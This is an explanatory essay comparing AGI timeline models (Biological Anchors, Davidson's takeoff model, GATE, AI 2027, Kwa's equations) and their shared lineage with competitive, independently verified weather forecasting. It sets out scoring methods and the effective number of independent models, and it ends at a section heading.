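# Why AGI forecasting has few independent modellers, compared with weather, macroeconomic and pandemic modelling

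## What does it mean to say that AGI forecasting has few independent modellers?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. AGI forecasters try to estimate when it will arrive. Some state a date or a probability, while others build a timeline model, which uses stated inputs and equations to calculate a date or a probability distribution for an AI milestone. Single researchers and small teams built most of the influential timeline models. Weather services, central banks and epidemiologists also use models, but in each of their fields many groups model the same thing at the same time and can compare results.

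In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat the small number of independent modellers as a weakness of AGI forecasting. They write that weather forecasting and macroeconomic modelling have competing research groups, national agencies and decades of refinement behind them, while compute-centric AGI forecasting, which is based mainly on how much computation is available to train and run AI, "remains a young field with few independent models and modelers". They find a closer match in early climate projection and pandemic preparedness modelling, where the stakes are also high, researchers understand the underlying dynamics poorly, and events are too rare to give forecasters regular feedback.

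The complaint is that AGI forecasting has too few separate models and too little outside checking. Individuals or single teams produced the influential models, and funders have put little money into alternatives. Outside researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or vary the assumptions. A field could fix either problem without fixing the other. For example, ten groups could adapt one team's spreadsheet without checking it, or ten sceptical groups could audit a field's only model.

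Sarma and colleagues' claim is decent evidence that people in the field hold this view, but weaker evidence about how many modellers there are. They say they did not carry out a systematic review, and they give no count of models or modellers. They also disclose that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of their text, while the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers caught invented citations and overstated claims in the drafts, and they checked every reference before publication. However, the literature they cover is mostly on blogs, forums and the websites of research organisations, and language models trained on such material will tend to repeat claims that are common in it.

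The observation predates the RAND report. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *AI Timelines* that his claims concerned topics that "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them". He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that, as he disclosed, had produced many of the technical reports he relied on. His subject was somewhat different from AGI: transformative AI, which he defined as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Estimating when it will arrive takes some knowledge of machine learning, neuroscience, animal behaviour, growth economics, probability and history, and no job or credential covers that combination. He also did not want to leave the question to AI researchers alone, which he thought would be like relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change.

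Karnofsky also doubted that forecasting transformative AI is a natural fit for an academic field. It seemed to him closer to the election model of FiveThirtyEight, an American news site, than to political science, and closer to financial trading than to academic economics. Traders try to predict whether a price will go up, while economists study questions such as why recessions happen. This difference helps explain why universities have not taken on the work. It explains less about why there are so few rival forecasters, because election forecasters and traders have plenty of competitors without a natural academic home. They also learn fairly quickly, from election results and closing prices, who was wrong. Karnofsky himself named an exception, climate science, which is an academic field that invests heavily in forecasting.

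Although there was no established field, Open Philanthropy commissioned outside experts to review its reports. Machine-learning researchers reviewed the main compute-based report, for instance, and economists reviewed one on explosive growth. Some reviewers disagreed with the reports on significant points, but objecting to an assumption does not produce a second forecast. Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. He rejected their conclusion that everyone should wait for a mature field of hundreds or thousands of experts before acting, partly because he expected better critics to appear only once more people took the hypothesis seriously.

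### Surveys, crowds and models

Many people give dates for AGI, but few build models to forecast it. Researchers survey AI experts, and forecasting platforms and prediction markets pool the guesses of large crowds. Neither activity requires anyone to build a model.

In January 2023, a literature review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, distinguished two kinds of timeline for general or transformative AI. A model-based timeline is the output of an explicit model. A judgement-based timeline is what a person or group predicts without one, though they may take models into account. The review listed five of each. The judgement-based timelines came from roughly a thousand people: 738 researchers who had answered a survey (17% of those invited), 314 users of the forecasting platform Metaculus, eight members of a forecasting team called Samotsvety, and two individuals.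 A handful of people built the five models, at least three of which had a single author.

The median dates of the judgement-based forecasts, which came from a thousand people, all fell between 2039 and 2060, while those of the five models ran from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. The judgements could have agreed so closely because people shared knowledge, or because everyone had read the same few things. Two of the judgement-based forecasts, those of the individuals Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, also relied on the models. Karnofsky drew on several of them, and Cotra derived her personal forecast from the one she had built, which Epoch AI's staff trusted most. Counting their dates as separate evidence would count some of the same reasoning twice.

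Surveys have since become more regular. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the eighth wave of a panel that began in 2025. In that wave, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) answered questions about AGI dates. Panels like this are useful for tracking opinion, but they don't add to the number of models.

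In *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) gave a general reason why the number of models matters, even if a thousand people are already making forecasts. He argued that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already running an implicit model, whose assumptions are hidden and whose consistency is untested. Once the modeller writes it down, other people can replicate the result, compare it with data, and vary the inputs widely to see which of them matter. Epstein also saw uses for models besides prediction, such as bounding the plausible outcomes or showing where the main uncertainties lie. That may be a fairer ambition for an AGI model than predicting the year AGI arrives.

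A survey result gives readers much less to examine than a model does. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires businesses to deploy the technology, but 69 years is a very large gap. Nobody can inspect the respondents' reasoning to find out which assumption produced it.

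Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. (The term means AI so capable that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.) Several of the reasons they listed concerned the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5 as he had previously assumed. He also cut the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The forecast still depends heavily on judgement, but the judgement enters through inputs that other people can see and change.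 A critic can, for example, accept the faster doubling, reject the lower requirement and work out what date follows.

An explicit model also gives forecasters something specific to check when a forecast fails. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that AI was speeding up progress at the AI company Anthropic to about 1.7 times the historical pace. They derived the figure from an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, which gave wide margins. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of so large a speed-up by that date below 4%. They looked for the error in the model's parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion. If they had forecast by intuition alone, they would have had no parameters or structure to examine.

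Forecasters' judgements do get scored against what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. But it is hard to draw conclusions about AGI from such scores. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the year's questions as people who expected it later. Two people can expect the same test scores next year and still disagree by decades about AGI, because one of them thinks the tests are a poor guide to real work. A modeller who uses test scores has to state how they relate to real work, so others can dispute that step.

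### How forecasters keep score

Several terms from weather forecasting recur whenever people compare AGI models with models elsewhere. Rain is the easiest way to explain them.

*Verification* is the routine comparison of forecasts with what happened, using an agreed score. Each evening a weather service publishes a chance of rain, and the next day it records whether rain fell. A common score for such forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each day, take the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all *N* days:

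Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90%, 60%, 20% and 10% chance of rain for four days, and it rains only on the first two. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, so the Brier score is 0.22 / 4 = 0.055.

Whether 0.055 is good depends on how hard the days were to forecast. *Skill* is how much more accurate a forecast is than a simple baseline, such as the historical average. If it rains on half of all days in this town, the baseline is to say 50% every time, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. The forecaster's skill is then 1 − 0.055/0.25 = 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the baseline. (Four days are far too few to take this seriously. A real comparison needs hundreds.)

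*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Good calibration does not guarantee a useful forecast. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day is well calibrated but has no skill.

An *ensemble* is a set of model runs, or of different models, that a forecaster combines into one forecast. If a weather service runs its model 20 times from slightly different starting measurements and it rains in 14 of the runs, the service might announce a 70% chance of rain.

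*Independence* is the degree to which models have separate structure, data and authors, so that they do not share errors. Two rain models that misplace the sea breeze in the same way will miss the same shower, and their agreement beforehand should have reassured nobody. A standard result in statistics puts a number on this. Take N models whose errors are equally large on average, with a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two. Averaging the models multiplies the variance of the error by

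ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

Averaging ten equally accurate models cuts the error variance to a tenth of a single model's if their errors are uncorrelated. If each pair of models has an error correlation of 0.8, the average still has 82% of a single model's variance, so the ten models are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

Weather forecasters can estimate ρ from long records of past errors. AGI has no arrival date yet against which to measure errors, so outsiders have to judge independence by how much structure, data and authorship the models share. Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and compute-centric models as "multiple independent forecasting approaches", and they take the common shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal for that reason. Elsewhere they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors. The warning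 seems more accurate, because some of the judgements in Epoch AI's review openly relied on the models. Several methods used by one team can also look more independent than they are. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher with six methods, one of which was a simplified version of another.

Judging whether the RAND claim is true requires knowing how far the models overlap as well as how many there are, and the number may have changed since the end of 2025, when Sarma and colleagues did most of their work. If there is a shortage, the rarity of the event could be enough to explain it, but so could a lack of money, trained people or an academic home. The remedy depends a good deal on the cause. For example, funding ten new teams would achieve little if the main obstacle is that nobody can tell which of them is right.

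## Which AGI timeline models exist, how do they work, and how independent are they?

Six timeline models account for most of the quantitative work on when AGI will arrive. Four organisations published them between 2020 and early 2026: Open Philanthropy, Epoch AI, METR and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In autumn 2026, economists published two models of AI automating AI research. These do not estimate a date for AGI, but they describe the feedback that drives the dates in most of the newer timeline models.

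### The calculation most of the models share

Most of the six contain the same division. The forecaster picks a quantity that rises as AI improves, estimates how much of it the milestone requires, and divides the distance still to go by the speed of travel. The usual quantity is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms:

years to the milestone = log(required / current effective compute) / log(annual growth)

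Annual growth is a multiple, so 2.5 means effective compute becomes two and a half times as large each year. The base of the logarithm makes no difference.

Ajeya Cotra's model, the earliest of the six, is an example. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post about her model, GPT-3 was the most advanced AI of 2020 and took about 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. Cotra's median estimate of what transformative AI would need was about 10³⁵ FLOP, or 10¹² times as much. If effective compute grows 2.5 times a year, closing that gap takes 12 / log₁₀(2.5), or about 30 years. Counting from 2020, that gives 2050, the date she published.

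In this formula, the date depends more on the growth rate than on the requirement. At growth of 2.5 times a year, overestimating the requirement tenfold makes the date only two and a half years too late. If growth is 5 times a year instead, the wait falls from 30 years to 17.

### Setting the requirement from the brain

Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called Biological Anchors, with a forecasting model written in Python. She asked in which year a developer could afford to train a transformative AI model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The answer depends on how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms and when somebody could pay for that much computation.

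No existing AI system could settle how much computation was enough, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that some amount is. But it is far from obvious what counts as "training" a brain. She used six answers, which Epoch AI set out in an explanation of her report:

| Anchor | What training a transformative model would resemble | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
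| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks with quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

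The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a small change has improved it. It ranges from one second to about thirty years across Cotra's three versions, and she considered it the largest source of uncertainty in the report. For the evolution estimate, she assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. She reserved the last 10% of the weight for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low.

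Estimating when someone could pay for the computation was easier, because Cotra could extend existing trends. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Multiplying these trends gives the growth of about 2.5 times a year used in the example above. The full model uses probability distributions instead of single numbers. It gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

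Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled that the model's output was close to her overall view when she published it, partly because other ways of approaching the question "didn't do much to push back". Little else existed at the time that could have challenged the model's output.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, keeps Cotra's framework but lets growth speed up. He wrote effective compute in the largest training run as a product:

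effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The growth rate of the product is the sum of the three growth rates. As AI improves, it automates some of the tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy. That raises all three growth rates, so AI improves faster and automates more tasks. This loop slows down because ideas get harder to find and because tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the gains from automating the others.

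Davidson mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, that takes eight years. Modelling investment more carefully lengthened the estimate to twelve years, and adding automation cut it to five. When he ran the model over the range of plausible inputs, the median was about three years.

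The model also gives a date for AGI, which Davidson defined as AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, he raised Cotra's median requirement from 10³⁵ to 10³⁶ FLOP because he thought AGI would be harder to build than transformative AI. The largest training run so far had used about 3 × 10²⁴, so his gap was again nearly twelve orders of magnitude. His median date was 2043. With the same distribution for the training requirement, Cotra's framework gave 2053, so the ten-year difference comes from how fast effective compute grows. Davidson allowed for higher spending on training, help from AI, and companies running trained AI on enormous amounts of computation.

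Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates spending on AI instead of taking it as an input. It is an integrated assessment model, a type economists developed to study climate change, and it has three modules. The first converts investment into effective compute, the second converts effective compute into the share of work tasks AI can do, and the third converts automation into economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that maximises the value of everyone's consumption over time. If the returns to automation are high, the planner spends more on chips and automation arrives sooner. Epoch AI offered the model as a tool for exploring scenarios. The AI Futures Project ran it with the median value of each parameter and got an AGI date of 2034.

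### Setting the requirement from benchmarks

By 2025, AI systems could do enough useful work for forecasters to extend a trend in what the systems achieved, without comparing them to the brain. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) did this in *Timelines Forecast* for the *AI 2027* scenario, with help from the forecasting company FutureSearch. Their milestone was a "superhuman coder", defined as an AI system that could do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The definition also required that the company could run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers on 5% of its computing budget.

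One of their two methods extends METR's time-horizon trend. In March 2025, the leading public model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, and the two forecasters estimated that this 15-minute time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about a month and a half, or 250 working hours. That thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or 45 months, which gives a date of December 2028.

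However, Jurkovic gave a 40% chance, and Eli Lifland 45%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings would then take 29 months, making the date August 2027. Their simulation also included the time needed to make the AI cheap and fast enough, the lead of companies' internal models over public ones, and some acceleration from AI helping with research. Both forecasters' medians were 2027, although Lifland thought the required time horizon was ten years.

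The other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR uses to compare AI with human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then added time for the ways real work is harder than the benchmark. Lifland allowed three months for handling large codebases, for example, and six for working without ready-made feedback. His median was 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027. FutureSearch's forecasters put their own estimates into the same structure and got 2032. After they all adjusted for factors outside both methods, the overall medians were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

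In December, the AI Futures Project replaced that forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which uses effective compute again. The modellers estimate how METR's time horizon rises with effective compute, guess the time horizon an automated coder would need, and from these work out how much effective compute it would require. The model then simulates the growth of effective compute, which depends on chips, human researchers and the help AI gives those researchers.

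In the simulation's next stage, after the automated coder, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the last stage, AI improves itself without human help. Whether that stage lasts months or progress slows depends largely on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's inputs, the first published median for the automated coder was late 2030. His own forecast was mid-2032, later mainly because he allowed for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data.

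In August 2026 the group changed how it sets the requirement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained that nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagreed about whether time horizons would double faster over time, which could change the date enormously. The three forecasters now preferred "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. This calculation uses the same crossing-time formula, with uplift in place of effective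 compute.

They also added AI companies' revenue as a third way to set the requirement, and each chose their own weights for the three methods. After further adjustments, their median dates for an automated coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

### Kwa's two equations

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, published a version with eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It is short enough to write out in full. The first equation describes progress in software:

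S′(t) = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

The second gives the fraction of AI research and development that AI has automated:

f(t) = σ( v × [log(C × S) − log E_hac] )

The symbols mean the following:

- S is the efficiency of AI algorithms, and S′ is the rate at which it rises.
- L is the amount of human research labour, and C is the amount of computation. Both follow paths that Kwa chose in advance.
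- f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do.
- α sets how much extra labour adds to progress, and ζ does the same for extra computation.
- β sets how quickly software improvements become harder to find.
- C × S is the effective compute of the best AI, and E_hac is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks.
- v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.
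- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 without reaching either.

The term L / (1 − f) creates the feedback. Kwa assumed that people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When AI can do half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when it can do 90%, each gets ten times as many. Better software raises f, and the extra people on each remaining task then improve the software faster. The exponent 1 − β counteracts this feedback. Dividing the first equation by S shows that software's percentage growth rate falls as S rises, unless labour, computation or automation rises enough to compensate.

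Kwa estimated that in January 2026 AI could do 25–50% of research tasks, software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and computation was growing 2.6-fold. Effective compute was therefore growing 13-fold a year. He also estimated that 1/v was between 1.5 and 4.2. At the midpoint of that range, effective compute has to rise about 17-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%. Using the midpoints of both ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% automation requires about two million times as much effective compute. At a steady 13-fold a year, that would take 5.7 years, until late 2031.

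In the full simulation the growth rates change over time, and the median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa did not put much weight on the exact year. He spent about 15 hours on the project and described his inputs as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around".

### Academic models of AI-automated research

Academic economists had written about automation and growth for years, but the models that put dates on AGI came from outside universities. In 2026 the two groups began to mix. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. Their answer uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In their baseline model, progress accelerates by itself if

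ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is its rate of improvement and C is AI capability (in Kwa's equations C stands for computation). The first term measures how past progress affects further progress. In most industries it is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first. The product measures the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

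Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them implied about 9%. By that rough estimate, this feedback was still too weak to sustain acceleration in September 2026, though it was getting stronger.

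A month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguished between AI becoming able to do more research tasks and AI doing the same tasks with less computation, which most earlier models do not. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, showed that both kinds of progress have to be fast enough for an intelligence explosion. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks it cannot do limit the pace of research. Companies have to spread the same chips over more tasks if it only becomes more capable.

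Tadepalli expressed each kind of progress as a return to research effort, which has to exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. He estimated returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide margins of error. Acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop is now, while Tadepalli asked whether recent trends would eventually make it strong enough, so their results don't contradict each other.

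Neither paper meets the strict definition of a timeline model, but both matter for forecasting dates because the strength of this loop determines whether the growth rate in the crossing-time formula stays constant or rises.

### The family tree

The acknowledgements, footnotes and data sections of these works record a lot of borrowing.

| Model | Structure it took from earlier work | Data, code and people it shares with other groups |
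|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors (2020) | Hans Moravec's and Ray Kurzweil's comparisons of computers with brains | Open Philanthropy employed Cotra |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Cotra's framework and training requirement | Open Philanthropy employed Davidson; Epoch AI wrote the code; Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave feedback |
| GATE (2025) | Cotra's link between computation and automation | Epoch AI, which had coded Davidson's model, built it |
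| AI 2027 forecast (2025) | METR's time-horizon extrapolation | METR's time horizons and RE-Bench |
| AI Futures Model (2025) | The AI 2027 forecast, and effective compute from the Cotra line | METR's time horizons; Lifland led both this and the AI 2027 forecast |
| Kwa's model (2026) | The AI Futures Model, simplified | METR published it; the near-term compute growth matches Epoch AI's estimates |
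| Cunningham and colleagues (2026) | Growth theory, including work by Davidson | Money and staff from METR; Epoch AI's capability index |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Growth theory | METR's time horizons; feedback from Davidson and Cunningham |

METR and Epoch AI contributed to more of these models than they published. METR supplied the measurements behind several of the models, published one itself and paid for part of another. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the organisation's staff coded Davidson's model and ran his simulations. Epoch AI released its own model two years later.

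Some people were also involved in more than one project. In a forum post about his report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson credited Kokotajlo with writing most of the section on the framework. Kokotajlo later co-wrote the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford University and Epoch AI, is one of Cunningham's co-authors and commented on Tadepalli's paper.

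Some of this reuse is ordinary good practice. METR's time horizons were probably the best data available, and a modeller who ignored them to stay independent would have made a worse forecast. Reuse also makes disagreements easier to trace. Davidson's date was ten years earlier than Cotra's with the same training requirement, so readers knew that the requirement didn't explain the difference.

A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* compared Cotra's framework to the physical models that climate scientists use, and argued that everyone should derive their timelines from variations on it instead of averaging it with cruder methods. This would help people see which inputs they disagree about, but every forecast would then miss whatever the framework misses. Climate modellers share code too, but they run many separately built models.

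For the AI 2027 forecast, FutureSearch's forecasters put their own numbers into a structure someone else had built. Their median was 2032, four years later than Lifland's, so independent judgement did make a difference. But outsiders cannot enter a number for a factor the structure leaves out, and FutureSearch noted in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

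Training data may well be such a blind spot. Davidson modelled software and computation, but not the supply of training data. Epoch AI listed data availability and quality among the things *GATE* leaves out. The AI Futures Project assumed that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and Kwa's equations have no term for data. If good training data becomes scarce, all four models will have given dates that are too early, and for the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues did include data as a possible bottleneck, which is one benefit of involving economists.

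### How many independent forecasts is that?

The earlier formula for averaging models, turned upside down, gives the number of fully independent models that N related ones are worth (r is the correlation between the errors of any two):

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

The six timeline models and the two academic ones make eight. If r is 0.7, then N_eff = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.7) = 8 / 5.9, or about 1.4, so the eight models together would be worth less than two unrelated ones.

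The 0.7 is only an illustration, and the true correlation would differ from pair to pair. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model surely share more errors with each other than either does with Biological Anchors. The published dates also refer to different milestones, from automated coding to a new Industrial Revolution, so averaging them literally would be a mistake. But however many models forecasters add, N_eff can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.43 when r is 0.7. Two models with a correlation of 0.2 have an N_eff of 1.67, more than any number of models with a correlation of 0.7.

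Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead found it somewhat encouraging that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all led to similar dates for an automated coder. This agreement is some evidence for those dates, because the three measurements have different flaws. But the evidence is limited, because each measurement is used only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The rest of the model, including how fast effective compute grows, is the same for all three, and the same three people chose the inputs.

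Kwa similarly wrote that any reasonable timelines model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it. He reached that view by trying variations on the AI Futures Model. His work is good evidence that the model's conclusions hold when it is simplified, but much weaker evidence about models with different starting assumptions.

Some models use neither an estimate of the brain's computing power nor a time horizon, but they tend to be crude. David Roodman extrapolated the growth of the world economy over thousands of years. In 2021, Davidson published a forecast that treats each year of research without AGI as a failed trial and asks how likely the next one is to succeed. Open Philanthropy published both. The AI Futures Project has also extrapolated AI companies' revenue on its own. If that revenue grew 4.1-fold a year from about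 $20 billion in 2025, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters themselves pointed out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. Peter Wildeford's model is closer to the main family because it extends time horizons, but it includes no feedback from AI to research.

With these included, there were about a dozen models by late 2026, several of which had appeared in the previous two years. The claim that there are few models is therefore becoming out of date, but there are fewer teams than models. Four organisations published the six main timeline models. The two academic papers bring the number of teams to at most six, and it may be lower because METR supported one of the papers.

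The models fall into even fewer lineages. One began with comparisons to the human brain and runs from Cotra through Davidson to GATE. Another began with METR's time horizons and the AI 2027 forecast. The two joined in the AI Futures Model, which combines effective compute with time horizons. Economists may be starting a third, since growth theory is much older than AGI forecasting, but so far they have taken most of their measurements from METR and Epoch AI. In October 2026 Tadepalli called the literature applying growth theory to AI progress "still-too-small". Sarma and colleagues' complaint about the lack of independent models therefore still holds if we count lineages, and largely holds if we count teams.

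## How does weather forecasting turn competition into better forecasts?

About ten weather centres run their own global models, and each learns every day how far off its forecasts were. They include the national services of the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, Canada, France, China, South Korea and Australia, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has 23 member states and has usually been the most accurate at ranges of several days. The centres compete on accuracy, but they share most of their observations and score themselves by common rules.

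### From observation to score

A weather model calculates how the atmosphere will change from its present state, so forecasters first have to work out what that state is. Satellites, ground stations, balloons, aircraft and buoys provide the measurements. According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the centre collects 800 million observations a day and feeds 60 million of them into its physics-based model. The measurements still have gaps, especially for wind over the tropics.

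Forecasters fill the gaps by data assimilation, which combines the observations with the previous forecast. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes the method most leading centres had adopted by then. The centre takes a forecast from a few hours earlier as a first guess and compares it with everything the instruments measured over, say, 12 hours. It then adjusts the starting state until the model's simulation of those hours fits the observations as closely as possible, allowing for errors in both. The result is the "analysis", a best estimate of the weather everywhere at one moment.

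From there the model steps forward a few minutes at a time. It divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for motion, mass and heat in each one. In ECMWF's model, the boxes are 9 km wide and stacked in 137 layers. Many clouds and gusts are smaller than a box, so modellers represent their effects with approximate formulas. Every centre uses the same basic equations, but the approximations and the methods of solving the equations differ.

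When the forecast date arrives, the centre compares the forecast with the new analysis and with direct measurements. Bauer and colleagues consider this daily, worldwide scoring a fundamental advantage over many other sciences because it shows modellers whether a change to their model helped.

Weather forecasters can also test a change before using it. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) describes how ECMWF compared a new version of its ensemble with the old one on more than 400 start dates between June 2022 and August 2024. The new version scored better in 73% of comparisons, although results in the tropics were mixed. ECMWF began using it in November 2024.

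### What the usual score means

The usual score for large-scale weather forecasts is the anomaly correlation. Forecasters most often apply it to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its sea-level value. This height is roughly 5 km, and a map of its highs and lows shows the broad pattern of the weather.

Anyone can predict that January will be colder than July, so forecasters first subtract the long-term average for the place and time of year. What remains is the anomaly. They then calculate how well the forecast anomalies match the real ones across the map:

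ACC = Σ (f − c)(a − c) / √[ Σ (f − c)² × Σ (a − c)² ]

Here f is the forecast at each point, a is the analysis and c is the long-term average. Centres also weight each point by the area it represents, and usually remove any average error across the region. A perfect forecast scores 1, or 100%, and a forecast unrelated to the weather scores about 0.

The score can be converted into a typical error. If the forecast anomalies are as large on average as the real ones, then

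forecast error / error from always predicting the average = √(2 × (1 − ACC))

| Anomaly correlation | Error, compared with always predicting the average | What it means to a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 24% | Roughly the score of today's three-day forecasts |
| 80% | 63% | The large-scale pattern is still informative |
| 60% | 89% | The usual limit of a useful forecast |
| 50% | 100% | No better than the long-term average |
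| 0% | 141% | No better than a random guess from past weather |

Bauer and colleagues describe scores above 80% as highly accurate. ECMWF (2015) claimed less, writing that at about 80% there is "still some skill in large-scale synoptic patterns" (the arrangement of highs and lows on a weather map). ECMWF's description seems fairer, because a forecast that scores 80% reduces the error by only a little more than a third. A single ECMWF forecast now typically falls to 60% on day eight or nine.

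### A day per decade

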